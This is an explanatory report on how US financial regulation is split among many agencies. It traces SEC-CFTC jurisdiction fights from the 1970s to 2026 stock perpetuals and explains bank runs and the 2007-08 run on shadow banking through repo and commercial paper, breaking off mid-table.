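# Fragmented US financial regulators and the gaps over shadow banking and crypto assets

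## How US financial regulators divide the work

Nine federal agencies and the fifty states share the regulation of finance in the United States, and no single body supervises the whole system. Congress built it piece by piece, usually after a crisis, and gave each new agency a particular kind of firm or contract to oversee. This works fairly well for businesses that fit one of these categories. Critics worry about businesses and products that don't, such as funds that take in cash much as a bank takes deposits, or digital tokens that resemble shares in some respects and gold in others. These can grow large while each agency regards them as another's responsibility. People have long disputed whether such gaps have caused real damage or are merely blamed for damage with other causes. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence too, since many separate bodies also share responsibility for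 overseeing AI in the United States.

### The agencies

The Congressional Research Service lists eight federal financial regulators in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The fuller table in *Who Regulates Whom* (Labonte, 2023) adds a ninth, which oversees farm lending.

| Regulator | What it covers | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks and federally chartered savings banks | Solvency |
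| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks; state banks that join the Federal Reserve System | Solvency; also lends to banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System; back-up power over other insured banks | Solvency; also insures deposits and winds up failed banks |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions, which are co-operatives that their members own | Solvency; also insures deposits |
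| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stocks, bonds, stock exchanges, brokers, investment funds and advisers | Disclosure and conduct |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures, most swaps, and the exchanges and dealers that handle them | Conduct |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which support mortgage lending | Solvency |
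| Farm Credit Administration | The Farm Credit System | Solvency |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Mortgages, credit cards and other consumer products, from banks and many other firms | Disclosure and conduct |
| The states | Insurers, money transmitters such as PayPal, state banks, some securities business | Solvency and conduct |

A bank's place in this table depends on its charter, the legal licence under which it operates, and only loosely on its activities. In a 2002 speech, FDIC chairman Don Powell asked why three banks on one street, selling the same products to the same customers, should have three different federal regulators (CU Times, *Powell asks for streamlined financial services regulatory structure*, 2002). Three such banks can still have different federal regulators today. A nationally chartered bank answers to the OCC. A state-chartered bank answers to its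 state and to either the Federal Reserve, if it has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it hasn't.

Large financial groups come under more regulators as they grow. Labonte gives an example in which the Federal Reserve oversees the parent company, the OCC its national bank, the SEC its securities arm and perhaps the CFPB its loan company. Insurance is the main exception to federal regulation. States license insurers, check that they can pay claims and approve their products, and no federal agency regulates insurance as the SEC regulates securities.

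### Solvency, disclosure and conduct

Three kinds of regulation matter most here. Prudential regulation aims to keep a firm able to pay what it owes, for instance by making it hold enough capital. Disclosure rules require a firm to publish the facts investors need. Conduct rules govern how a firm treats customers and other traders, and ban fraud, manipulation and abusive lending.

An agency can have strong powers for one of these jobs and almost none for another. For example, a bank examiner who finds reckless lending can order the bank to stop, and the authorities can close the bank if the problems become severe enough. The SEC has no comparable power over a company that sells shares to the public. The company may pursue a foolish plan with investors' money as long as it describes the plan and its risks honestly. SEC registration means that the company has filed the required information,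 but it doesn't mean that the SEC endorses the investment.

Even the SEC's capital rules for brokers are meant only to make a failing broker stop trading while it still has enough to pay its customers back. Labonte points out that the agency cannot seize a troubled broker or make it merge with a healthier one. The CFTC has authority mainly over derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, and has only weak authority over trade in the underlying asset. For example, it supervises the market in wheat futures but not the sale of wheat.

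Regulators also don't always use their legal powers, and the CFPB in 2026 is an extreme example. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to bring consumer protection into one agency. Its legal authority remains broad, but its leadership has chosen to use less of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. The bureau said it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the legal limits of its authority.

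The CFPB's staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026. In March, the CFPB (2026) filed a plan in court to cut its supervision division from 350 people to 77. A judge put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026).

### Ways to draw the lines

Suppose an insurance company starts making home loans. There are four obvious ways to decide who should watch it.

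When an insurer makes mortgage loans, who oversees them depends on how the country divides its regulators. Under division by institution, the insurance supervisor does, because the firm is an insurer. Under division by function, the regulator responsible for lending does. Division by product is narrower, with a mortgage regulator overseeing mortgages whoever sells them. In practice function and product overlap, and many writers treat them as one. Under division by objective, which specialists call "twin peaks", one agency checks that the insurer can pay its debts and another checks that it treats borrowers fairly, and both agencies do the same for other kinds of firms.

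A government can also merge all financial oversight into a single agency. Almost 40 countries had done so, according to an essay for the World Economic Forum (2013) by the first chairman of the single regulator that Britain set up in 1997 and has since abandoned. A survey on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) listed Japan, Singapore and Germany as having a single regulator, the Netherlands and Switzerland as using the twin peaks model, Italy and France as dividing oversight by function, and China and Mexico as dividing it by institution.

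The United States uses most of these methods at once. It regulates banks by type of institution, as Powell's street shows. It regulates securities and derivatives mainly by product, so a bank that trades swaps answers to the SEC or the CFTC as well as its bank supervisor. The CFPB oversees consumer products across many kinds of firm with a single objective, which makes it the closest US equivalent to one of the twin peaks, though Congress exempted car dealers, insurers and several other groups. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and officials, compared 17 jurisdictions in 2008 and treated the United States as an exception because of its many federal and state authorities, according to *G-30 speaks out on structure of financial supervision*.

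Risk can come from a firm, a market or a product, and Labonte argues that all three need some form of regulation because the law cannot easily make similar activities uniform. Mixing these approaches creates many boundaries between regulators' responsibilities.

### Perimeter, gap, overlap and arbitrage

The regulatory perimeter is the legal limit of what an agency may supervise. For example, an adviser to private investment funds must register with the SEC once it manages more than $150 million, but an adviser doing the same work with $140 million can stay outside the perimeter. Firms do not have to prove that they are outside it before they start selling something new. An agency that thinks they are inside it has to bring a case, which takes staff, money and often years.

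A jurisdictional gap exists when no regulator has the legal power to supervise an activity for the risk in question. Currency trading is the standard example. Trillions of dollars change hands every day, but Labonte writes that no US agency has authority over the market itself. Regulators do supervise many of the banks that trade in it, including some of its largest participants.

Regulators overlap when two or more of them have power over the same activity. The OCC examines national banks for soundness, for example, and the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if a bank failed, has back-up authority to examine them too. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) distinguishes overlap from fragmentation, where several agencies work in the same broad area, and from duplication, where two agencies do the same thing to the same firm. GAO found that fragmentation and overlap had led to inconsistent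 examinations and uneven consumer protection. But state regulators, who had an interest in protecting their jobs, and consumer groups without that interest both told GAO that a second regulator can act when the first is slow.

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a legal form, product or charter because its regulator is more lenient. A bank that finds the OCC too strict about property lending might convert to a state charter and keep making the same loans from the same branch. GAO also heard a more favorable view, that competition among bank regulators encourages them to innovate and lets a business find the one whose approach suits it. Both views can be true of the same switch, and whether it is harmful depends largely on whether the bank is escaping pointless paperwork or a limit that protected its depositors.

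### One share price, several regulators

The boundaries between regulators are easiest to see through an example. An investor expects a company's shares, now priced at $50, to rise and wants the gain on 1,000 of them.

An investor can simply buy 1,000 shares at $50 each, for $50,000, and gain $5,000 if the price rises to $55. The investor can instead use a future, which is a contract to buy 1,000 shares in three months at a price fixed today, close to $50. A third option is a swap with a dealer, who agrees to pay the investor $1,000 for every dollar the share price rises. The investor pays the dealer $1,000 for every dollar it falls, plus a financing charge. Fees and interest aside, all three produce the same $5,000 gain.

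The SEC regulates a company's shares and swaps based on that one company's stock. The SEC and the CFTC jointly regulate futures on a single company's shares, because the law classes them as both securities and futures. For a broad stock index, the SEC regulates funds that hold the shares, while the CFTC regulates futures and swaps on the index. If a swap dealer is a bank, a bank supervisor also oversees its ability to pay. This division reflects political settlements going back to the 1970s and 1980s rather than any economic theory.

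The split between the SEC and the CFTC costs investors money even when nothing goes wrong. For example, an investor who owns $1 million of shares might sell index futures as protection. The futures position gains when the shares fall, so the two positions together carry much less risk than either alone. But brokers and clearing houses require collateral, called margin, under separate SEC and CFTC rules, and the investor may have to post it on each position with no reduction for the offsetting risk. On June 26, 2026, the two agencies jointly asked for advice on aligning those requirements, according to Law360's *SEC, CFTC Seek Input To Align Portfolio Margining Rules*. GAO had criticized a similar mismatch between the agencies' rules for swaps ten years earlier.

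### Why banks accept supervision

Regulators watch banks much more closely than most financial firms because of the risk of bank runs. For example, a bank might have $100 million of assets, with $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans that borrowers will repay over many years. It owes its depositors $90 million, which they can withdraw at any time. The remaining $10 million is capital, the owners' stake.

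One morning depositors ask for $60 million. The bank hands over its cash and must quickly sell loans to raise another $50 million. Buyers can see that it is desperate and offer 80 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell loans worth $62.5 million. The $12.5 million loss wipes out its capital. The bank now holds $27.5 million of loans but still owes $30 million, so the depositors who waited cannot all get their money back. Nothing was wrong with the loans, but anyone who suspected that others would withdraw had good reason to withdraw first, so a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

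Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than the owners' stake could buy, makes this worse. The bank above has assets of ten times its capital. If it had $5 million of capital and $95 million of deposits instead, the multiple would be twenty. A withdrawal of only $30 million would then force it to sell $25 million of loans for $20 million, and the $5 million loss would wipe out its capital. With the original $10 million, it would have survived the same withdrawal with half its capital left. The bank with $5 million of capital would also fail without a run if its assets lost 5 percent of their value.

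Two public protections are meant to stop runs. The FDIC guarantees individual accounts up to $250,000, so most depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Depositors with more than that still do, and most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in a run in March 2023, were above the limit. The Federal Reserve's discount window lets banks borrow against their loans instead of selling them quickly for, say, 80 cents on the dollar.

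Both protections shift risk to the public. Banks pay premiums into the insurance fund, but if these run short, the FDIC can draw up to $100 billion from the Treasury. Insurance also gives depositors less reason to watch how their bank lends. The bank's owners keep the profits from successful gambles, while the insurer bears much of the loss from failed ones. So the government requires insured banks to hold capital and enough liquid assets to meet withdrawals, open their books to examiners, and obey orders to cut back risky business. Banks that don't comply can lose their insurance or their charter. They accept these conditions because insured deposits are a cheap and steady source of funds.

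Customers of a failed stockbroker get less protection than bank depositors. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, a non-profit that Congress set up in 1970, covers accounts up to $500,000 if a broker fails or steals from them. It does not cover market losses and has no power to examine brokers. A firm without a bank charter that funds long-term loans with short-term borrowing can suffer the same kind of run described above. It has no deposit insurance or routine access to the discount window, and it may have no federal supervisor checking its capital.

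## Stock-index futures and the split between the SEC and the CFTC

In the 1930s, Congress wrote many of the laws that still divide American finance. Traders then bought and sold futures on wheat, corn and cotton but not on shares, so Congress had no reason to consider which agency should regulate a contract that was both a future and a security. The SEC, the CFTC and the exchanges they oversee have argued over that question since 1975.

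### The laws of the 1930s

Thousands of banks failed in the early years of the Depression, many of them in runs. In the Banking Act of 1933, better known as Glass-Steagall, Congress created the FDIC to insure deposits. It also separated ordinary banks from investment banks, the firms that sell new shares and bonds. Many in Congress believed that banks had gambled with deposits and pushed bad securities on their own customers.

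People who bought new shares in the 1920s often knew very little about the company behind them. The Securities Act of 1933 therefore made companies register new shares and publish the facts an investor would need. Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to curb price-rigging and speculation with borrowed money in trading after that first sale. The act created the SEC to police the exchanges and let the Federal Reserve limit how much investors could borrow to buy shares.

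Congress passed the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936 in response to farmers, who had complained for decades that speculators in Chicago could push crop prices up or down. The act banned manipulation, confined futures trading to licensed exchanges and allowed limits on how much one speculator could hold. The Department of Agriculture administered it. The act applied mostly to farm products and outlawed nearly all options on them, as Chief Judge Cummings (1982) recounted in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*.

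### Everything except onions

By the early 1970s traders were also buying and selling futures on coffee, sugar and foreign currencies, which the 1936 act did not cover. Congress set out to close that gap in 1974. It took futures away from the Department of Agriculture, gave them to a new agency, the CFTC, and rewrote the definition of "commodity". The word now covered a list of farm products plus all other goods and articles except onions, and all services, rights and interests on which anyone trades futures, now or later. (Congress had banned onion futures in 1958, after growers blamed speculators for a collapse in prices. It has since added film box-office receipts to the exceptions.)

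Cummings pointed out that under this definition, anything except onions could become a commodity because an exchange began trading futures on it. That included mortgages and, in principle, shares.

Congress also made the CFTC's power over futures exclusive, which shut out other federal agencies and the states. The Chicago Board of Trade, then a major futures exchange, had led the lobbying for a single regulator. A second clause preserved the SEC's existing powers, except where the CFTC's exclusive power applied. The Treasury had asked for a third clause to spare banks a second regulator. It barred the CFTC from regulating trades in foreign currency and government securities unless they were futures traded on an exchange. Much of the gap in the oversight of currency trading goes back to this clause, so Congress created that gap deliberately to avoid overlapping regulation.

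The 1974 bill that created the CFTC amended a farm law, so the agriculture committees of the House and Senate handled it, and they have overseen the agency ever since. Other committees oversee the SEC, and this split has made the two agencies hard to merge.

### Mortgage options that nobody could trade

The SEC and the CFTC first clashed over mortgages. The Government National Mortgage Association, known as Ginnie Mae, guarantees certificates that pass on the payments from a pool of home loans. The certificates lose value when interest rates rise, so their owners wanted protection.

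Suppose a mortgage bank owns $1 million of these certificates. It can sell futures, which commit it to deliver certificates in three months for $1 million. If the certificates fall to $950,000, the bank loses $50,000 on them and gains $50,000 on the futures. If they rise to $1,050,000, a loss on the futures offsets the gain on the certificates. Or the bank can pay perhaps $15,000 for an option, the right to sell at $1 million. Then it can lose no more than the $15,000 if the certificates fall, and if they rise to $1,050,000, it lets the option lapse and keeps $35,000 of the gain. Both contracts protect the bank against falling prices, and the exchanges that sell them compete for the same customers.

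The Chicago Board of Trade opened trading in Ginnie Mae futures on October 20, 1975, with the CFTC's approval. The SEC (1975) wrote to the CFTC about them within a month. It asked Congress that year, and again in 1978, to remove securities from the CFTC's jurisdiction. Congress refused both times, though in 1978 it told the CFTC to keep the SEC informed. Sales of the futures grew to about 2.3 million contracts in 1981, each on $100,000 of mortgages.

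In February 1981 the SEC allowed a rival exchange, the Chicago Board Options Exchange (now Cboe), to trade options on Ginnie Mae certificates. The Board of Trade sued, and the case went to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The SEC conceded that the certificates were securities that had also become commodities when futures trading in them started in 1975. The 1974 act gave the CFTC exclusive power over transactions, including options, "involving" futures, and Judge Cummings read "involving" broadly. He concluded that only the CFTC could regulate the options, because they served the same purposes as the futures and prices in the two markets would affect each other.

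The CFTC had not let anyone trade Ginnie Mae options, however. It had suspended all commodity options in 1978 after persistent abuses, and Congress had written the ban into law. The CFTC could lift the ban by sending Congress a proposal and waiting thirty days, but it had not done so for Ginnie Mae options. They were therefore illegal on every exchange in the country, even though mortgage bankers and Ginnie Mae itself had welcomed them and two agencies had claimed jurisdiction over them.

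### The Shad-Johnson accord

While the judges were still considering the case, the chairmen of the two agencies, John Shad of the SEC and Phillip Johnson of the CFTC, negotiated a settlement. They agreed that each option should be regulated by the agency that regulates its underlying instrument. The court said that agencies cannot change their legal powers by agreement, so Congress had to enact the settlement, which it did almost word for word. The Supreme Court then vacated the ruling as moot.

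| Contract | Regulator under the accord |
|---|---|
| Options on shares, stock indexes and mortgage securities | SEC |
| Futures on broad stock indexes, and options on those futures | CFTC, with a say for the SEC |
| Futures on a single company's shares or a narrow index | Banned |

Meanwhile, the Kansas City Board of Trade had opened the first stock-index future in February 1982, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had followed with one on the S&P 500 in April. The parties settle these contracts in cash because a stock index is a number and can't be delivered. The accord gave the CFTC, which had grown out of the grain trade, authority over these contracts, although their value came entirely from shares.

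The Senate Banking Committee (1982) wanted the SEC to have more influence over new index futures than the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had over futures on government debt. The SEC soon used that influence when the CME proposed a future on 35 energy stocks. In *Statement of James C. Treadway, Jr.*, SEC commissioner Treadway (1983) objected that oil drillers, oil producers and similar businesses made up over 99 percent of the index's value. The worry was that traders could use a future on a narrow index to get around the ban on single-stock futures. What counted as narrow remained in dispute. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC turned down futures on the Dow Jones transportation and utilities averages in the 1990s, partly because each contained fewer than 25 companies, while the CFTC denied that an index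 had to be broad at all. The Board of Trade won the case that followed.

### A security and a future at once

In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade "index participations", and two other exchanges proposed their own versions. Suppose an index stands at 300 and each unit pays 100 times the index. The buyer pays the seller $30,000 in cash and then receives quarterly payments in place of dividends. On set days the buyer can demand payment at the index's current value, so if the index has risen to 330, the seller owes $33,000. The seller need not own any shares but must post collateral worth 150 percent of the unit's value.

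The buyer sees something like a fund that owns the shares in the index, while the seller sees something like a future. The SEC considered the buyer's side, decided that the units were securities and approved them in April 1989. The CFTC (1989) told senators the next month that they were futures. The futures exchanges sued, and the same appeals court had to decide which they were. Judge Frank Easterbrook compared the question to "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes" in the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989).

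Easterbrook concluded that neither agency was wrong. The units had some features of both securities and futures but did not fully fit either category, because their inventors had designed them to be new. Courts at the time normally deferred to the responsible agency when a law was unclear (the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024), but here both agencies claimed to be responsible. The accord had settled who regulated options and left the 1974 rule in place for everything else. Under that rule, the CFTC has exclusive power over a futures contract, even if the contract is also a security. In August the court set aside the SEC's approval of the units, which had begun trading in May.

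In court, the SEC's lawyer agreed that the CFTC could have approved the same product in 1987 if the futures exchanges had asked, but said that it no longer could in 1989 because the SEC had acted first. The judges found nothing in either law that gave authority over a product to whichever agency acted first.

Easterbrook predicted that such fights would recur with each new instrument unless Congress merged the agencies or divided their functions more cleanly, and he doubted that a clean division would last. The CFTC defended the split by arguing that a new product can reach the market if either agency approves it. That is a reasonable argument for having two regulators, but the court cases count against it, because in both of them one agency had approved the product and the other's exclusive power still stopped it.

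The lasting harm to investors was probably small. In 1993 the American Stock Exchange, one of the three exchanges that lost the case, listed the first US exchange-traded fund. The fund actually owned the shares in the S&P 500, so it was plainly a security, and its units traded all day. It gave investors much of what index participations had offered.

### The crash of 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Much of the argument afterwards was about the link between shares traded in New York and index futures traded in Chicago.

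Many pension funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as share prices fell. Heavy selling pushed the futures below the value of the shares in the index. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices in New York and prompted the funds to sell more futures. The SEC oversaw the share trading in this loop, and the CFTC oversaw the futures trading.

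President Reagan appointed a panel under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the October 1987 stock market crash. The panel, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), argued that shares, index futures and stock options were economically one market. Its first recommendation was that a single agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, should coordinate the few rules that affect all three, including collateral requirements and trading halts. It did not propose merging the SEC and the CFTC. Even so, the brokers' self-regulatory body, the NASD (1988), rejected the idea of a "super" regulator in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee in March 1988.

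Divided oversight probably explains little of the October 1987 crash, since share prices in Europe and Asia collapsed in the same days. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* attributed the fall to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors, and judged that markets and regulators had handled the volume relatively well. But GAO also found that regulators and exchanges had no formal plan for trouble that spread from one market to another, and that no agency was responsible for making one.

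Exchanges at first kept acting alone. Two months after the Brady report, the New York Stock Exchange was restricting the use of its electronic order system for trades between shares and futures on volatile days, and WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination* criticized such decisions for ignoring related markets. Reagan chose a committee, the President's Working Group, over a lead agency. It brought together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, and the White House (1988) gave it a list of issues that began with manipulation across markets. By October 1988 the stock and futures exchanges had agreed to halt trading together after a large fall, and the SEC and the CFTC had approved. The separate regulators did coordinate on trading halts, but only after a crash had exposed the need.

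### Single-stock futures

The accord's ban on futures on individual shares was meant as a stopgap, but it lasted eighteen years. The dispute over jurisdiction kept it in place, according to a commissioner's statement that the CFTC published in 2020. Congress replaced the ban with today's joint regulation in December 2000, in the same law that exempted most swaps from regulation by either agency.

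Writing the joint rules took almost two years. Two exchanges, NQLX and OneChicago, opened on November 8, 2002. OneChicago got the SEC's approval for its collateral rules only the night before, as WatersTechnology's *NQLX, OneChicago Go Live* reported, although a software fault had caused it to miss an earlier date in October. NQLX closed within a few years. OneChicago listed futures on about 1,800 shares and funds but never attracted much trading, and it closed on September 18, 2020. It had to end its registration with each regulator separately. The SEC (2021) recorded that its registration as a securities exchange ended on September 30 and its CFTC registration on December 21.

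The usual complaint about joint oversight concerns margin. Securities regulators have traditionally treated margin as a limit on borrowing, while in futures markets it is a deposit against likely losses and so can be much smaller. The minimum for single-stock futures was 20 percent, so a future on $50,000 of shares required a deposit of $10,000. MetroTrade's *Single Stock Futures* describes this minimum as a compromise between the two approaches and blames it for the product's failure, though MetroTrade is a futures broker and has an interest in low margins. In 2008 OneChicago asked the agencies to cut the minimum to 15 percent, which would have reduced the deposit to $7,500. The agencies made the cut in 2020, a month after OneChicago had closed.

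The agencies had set margins for security futures by comparison with stock options, and OneChicago never accepted the comparison. Its letter to both agencies, *Customer Margin Rules Relating to Security Futures* (2020), offered statistical tests of whether the two products were alike. The CFTC commissioner wrote that the margin cut might have come too late for OneChicago, and regretted that the agencies had still not based margins on measured risk.

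Needing two agencies to agree meant a twelve-year wait for a five-point margin cut, but that may not be why single-stock futures failed in the US. If it were, futures on American shares should have done better where the SEC and the CFTC did not jointly set the rules. The German exchange Eurex lists futures on 114 US companies, yet in January 2026 it traded just 150 contracts on shares in the S&P 500, according to Global Trading's *CME Group to launch US single stock futures*. That was an unusually bad month, but the percentage fall implies only about 5,000 contracts in December. Eurex is an imperfect comparison, since most people who trade American shares are in America, but its low volume suggests weak demand. Cutting the margin didn't bring a quick revival either, as no US exchange listed the contracts again for almost six years.

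Futures on individual shares thrive in India, as Goyder and Doherty (2026) report in *Traders are getting a new tool to wager on the biggest U.S. stocks*, so nothing is wrong with the product itself. But American traders could make the same bet with options, which they were used to, and later with funds that multiply a share's daily moves. Many brokers now charge no commission on options, while futures customers generally pay one. Ownership was also awkward at OneChicago, which Lothian (2020), who edits a newsletter on the futures industry, described as a joint venture among competitors that fell apart.

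Joint oversight probably weakened an already weak product. The ban may have done more damage than anything that came after it, because it left options without competition in the American market for eighteen years. If so, the split between the agencies is still partly to blame, but more because of their quarrel in the early 1980s than because of the joint rules of 2002.

A better test of joint oversight began on July 27, 2026, when the CME launched futures on more than 50 large companies with approval from both agencies. The CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had said a few days earlier that the first attempt "failed miserably". This time the CME has signed up more than 35 retail brokers and offers smaller contracts on 10 shares as well as the standard 100. If the futures succeed under joint oversight, it will be hard to argue that such oversight caused OneChicago to fail. However, Clancy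 (2026) reported in *Regulatory clarity urged for CME's single-stock futures* that SEC rules on short selling and market access may discourage brokers from taking part.

### Stock perpetuals

Easterbrook's prediction held up again in November 2026. The new instrument was the stock perpetual, a bet on one company's share price with no expiry date. Regular payments between the two sides keep its price close to the share's. The CFTC let these contracts go ahead by letting its 45-day review period expire, according to Ledger Insights' *CFTC turns Cboe’s own words against it in stock perpetuals lawsuit* (2026). The CFTC treats them as single-stock futures. A group that includes Cboe sued almost immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Cboe Joins Alliance Challenge to CFTC’s Equity Perpetuals Treatment* (2026).

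The CME filed a brief on the same side, arguing that the contracts are swaps (Jakubowski 2026, *CME backs lawsuit challenging CFTC approval of equity perpetual futures*). The label matters because the SEC regulates swaps on a single company's shares. But the SEC doesn't want to take the contracts over. Law360's *SEC, Platforms Back CFTC In Stock Perpetuals Challenge* reports that it has backed the CFTC in court, eight months after the two agencies signed an agreement to stop fighting over jurisdiction. The agencies were on opposite sides in 1981 and 1989 and are allies now, but in all three cases exchanges went to court over a product that threatened their business. Competitors have a reason to sue over a product's label as long as the law has different rules for futures, swaps and securities, even when the regulators agree.

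## The run on shadow banks in 2007 and 2008

In this report, shadow banking means funding long-term assets with short-term, run-prone borrowing outside insured banks. The economist Paul McCulley coined the term in 2007. In the years before that, shadow banking had become a much larger business than index futures, which the SEC and the CFTC had both claimed the power to regulate, but no agency claimed authority over all of it. It turned mortgages and other long-term loans into something savers could treat like a bank account, and then suffered the kind of run that deposit insurance had largely ended at ordinary banks.

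### From a mortgage to a money market fund

In shadow banking, several firms share the work that an ordinary bank does alone. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) divides this work into seven steps, from making the loan to raising cash from savers.

A finance company might make a $200,000 subprime mortgage, which is a home loan to someone with a weak credit record. It raises the money by selling commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. It then sells the loan to a conduit, a shell company that a bank has usually set up to hold loans until there are enough to package. The conduit raises its money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on the loans.

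An investment bank then gathers several thousand such loans, worth perhaps $500 million, and sells securities that pay out from the pool. The owners of the safest $400 million have first claim on the payments, so they lose nothing until losses pass $100 million. Rating agencies gave many such securities their top grade. The investment bank could also combine the riskier securities from many pools into a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and sell most of the CDO as safe by the same reasoning. It financed its unsold securities with repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price.

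Money market funds, at the end of the chain, bought the commercial paper and lent on repo, and they promised savers that a $1 share would stay worth $1. Savers could withdraw any day, while a homeowner might have thirty years to repay. Pozsar and colleagues found that car loans and credit card debts usually went through only three steps. Subprime mortgages went through seven or more, because low-quality loans needed more repackaging before a money market fund could accept them.

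The system suited companies with a lot of cash, because the FDIC then insured accounts only up to $100,000, which was little use to a company with $50 million to keep safe for a week. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) explains that collateral took the place of deposit insurance for these lenders. If the borrower defaulted, the lender could keep or sell the collateral.

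Shadow banks relied on private promises instead of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Banks agreed to lend to conduits if the conduits could not sell their commercial paper, and insurers guaranteed securities against default. Pozsar and colleagues argue that these promises were underpriced because rating agencies, investors and regulators underestimated how far the prices of highly rated securities would fall together in a crisis.

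Shadow banking liabilities were estimated at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion at traditional banks. The $22 trillion counts some money more than once. If a money market fund buys $1 million of a conduit's paper, for example, the total includes both the paper and the fund's shares. It also includes the liabilities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which investors believed the government would rescue. The figure is a better measure of how much borrowing depended on the system than of how much credit reached households and firms.

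### The regulator of each link

Most links in this chain had a regulator, but no regulator was responsible for assessing whether the whole chain could survive if savers wanted their money back.

| Link | Regulator before the crisis | Main limit on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage companies outside banks | States, with some federal consumer rules | No federal solvency supervision |
| Conduits | Bank supervisors, through the sponsoring bank | Rules required little capital for the bank's promise to fund the conduit |
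| Mortgage securities and CDOs | SEC | Disclosure rules only, and dealers sold many CDOs privately without registering them |
| Rating agencies | SEC, under a 2006 law | Congress barred the SEC from regulating rating methods |
| Investment banks | SEC | Firm legal power over brokerage units, but supervision of the parent only by consent |
| Repo | No single regulator | No complete data on loans between dealers |
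| Money market funds | SEC | Limits on what funds could hold, but no capital requirement |

Bank supervisors had the clearest opportunity to act, because they could see the banks' regulatory arbitrage and had written the rule that allowed it. They generally required a bank to hold $8 of capital against $100 of business loans on its books. If the bank moved the loans to a conduit and promised short-term funding in case the conduit ran out of cash, the requirement could be as low as 80 cents, even though the bank still stood to take the loans back in a crisis.

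GAO explained in 2009 that the SEC limited investment banks' borrowing through its capital rule for brokers, while companies that owned ordinary banks had to meet capital requirements much like those of the banks themselves. Companies that owned savings banks, such as the insurer AIG, did not have to meet such requirements.

### A change in the haircut

A repo lender protects itself by lending less than the collateral is worth, and the percentage shortfall is called the haircut. If a borrower hands over securities worth *C* and receives a loan of *F*, the haircut is 1 − *F*/*C*, so a $95 loan on $100 of securities has a haircut of 5 percent. The borrower has to cover the haircut with its own money, so the most it can hold in securities is its equity divided by the haircut.

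At a haircut of 2 percent, a borrower can buy $100 of securities with $2 of equity and a $98 repo loan. If the loan falls due the next morning and the lender now wants a 10 percent haircut, it will lend only $90 on the same securities. The borrower has no spare cash to cover the $8 difference, because its $2 is already tied up in the securities. At the new haircut, $2 supports only $20 of securities, so the borrower must sell $80 of them and repay $80 of the loan, leaving it with $20 of securities and an $18 loan.

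That assumes the borrower can sell at full price. If the price of all $100 of securities falls by 1 percent during the rush to sell, the borrower's equity drops to $1, which supports only $10 of securities. A 2 percent fall leaves it with no equity. Other firms that own the same securities also lose money, which gives their lenders a reason to ask for larger haircuts.

Lenders can run on a shadow bank by declining to renew their overnight loans, without any depositor queuing outside a branch.

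### Repo or commercial paper

Gorton and Metrick call the crisis a run on repo. They obtained haircuts from dealers, along with 392 series of spreads, which measure the extra interest that investors demand on riskier assets. Their average haircut across nine classes of collateral, excluding US Treasury debt, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some classes of security. The top investment banks had been funding roughly half their assets with repo.

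Gorton and Metrick also asked why trouble in subprime mortgages spread to securities backed by car loans and credit cards. They compared spreads on those securities with an index of subprime mortgages and with a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other. The bank measure was normally about 0.08 percentage points, but it rose to 0.96 in September 2007 and peaked at 3.64 in October 2008. Spreads on the car-loan and credit-card securities moved with this measure rather than with the subprime index. Gorton and Metrick acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that investors were worried about the banks as well as the mortgages.

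Their estimate of the damage depends on the size of the repo market, which nobody knew. For example, they point out that in a $10 trillion market, a 20 percent haircut would leave borrowers $2 trillion short. ICMA, the trade association for international bond markets, objects that the calibration of their model is fundamentally flawed. Its members have an interest in the dispute because the research encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts.

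Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) made a more detailed challenge in *Sizing Up Repo*, measuring lending as well as haircuts. They collected about 16,000 repo loans from the SEC filings of the 20 largest money market fund groups, which held more than 80 percent of the industry's assets. They added survey data on securities lenders, the other big source of cash. Together, the data covered more than half of the repo money entering shadow banking from outside.

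They then measured how much short-term money financed private asset-backed securities, meaning those not backed by a government agency, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

| Source of short-term funding | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | $1,173 billion | $511 billion | $662 billion |
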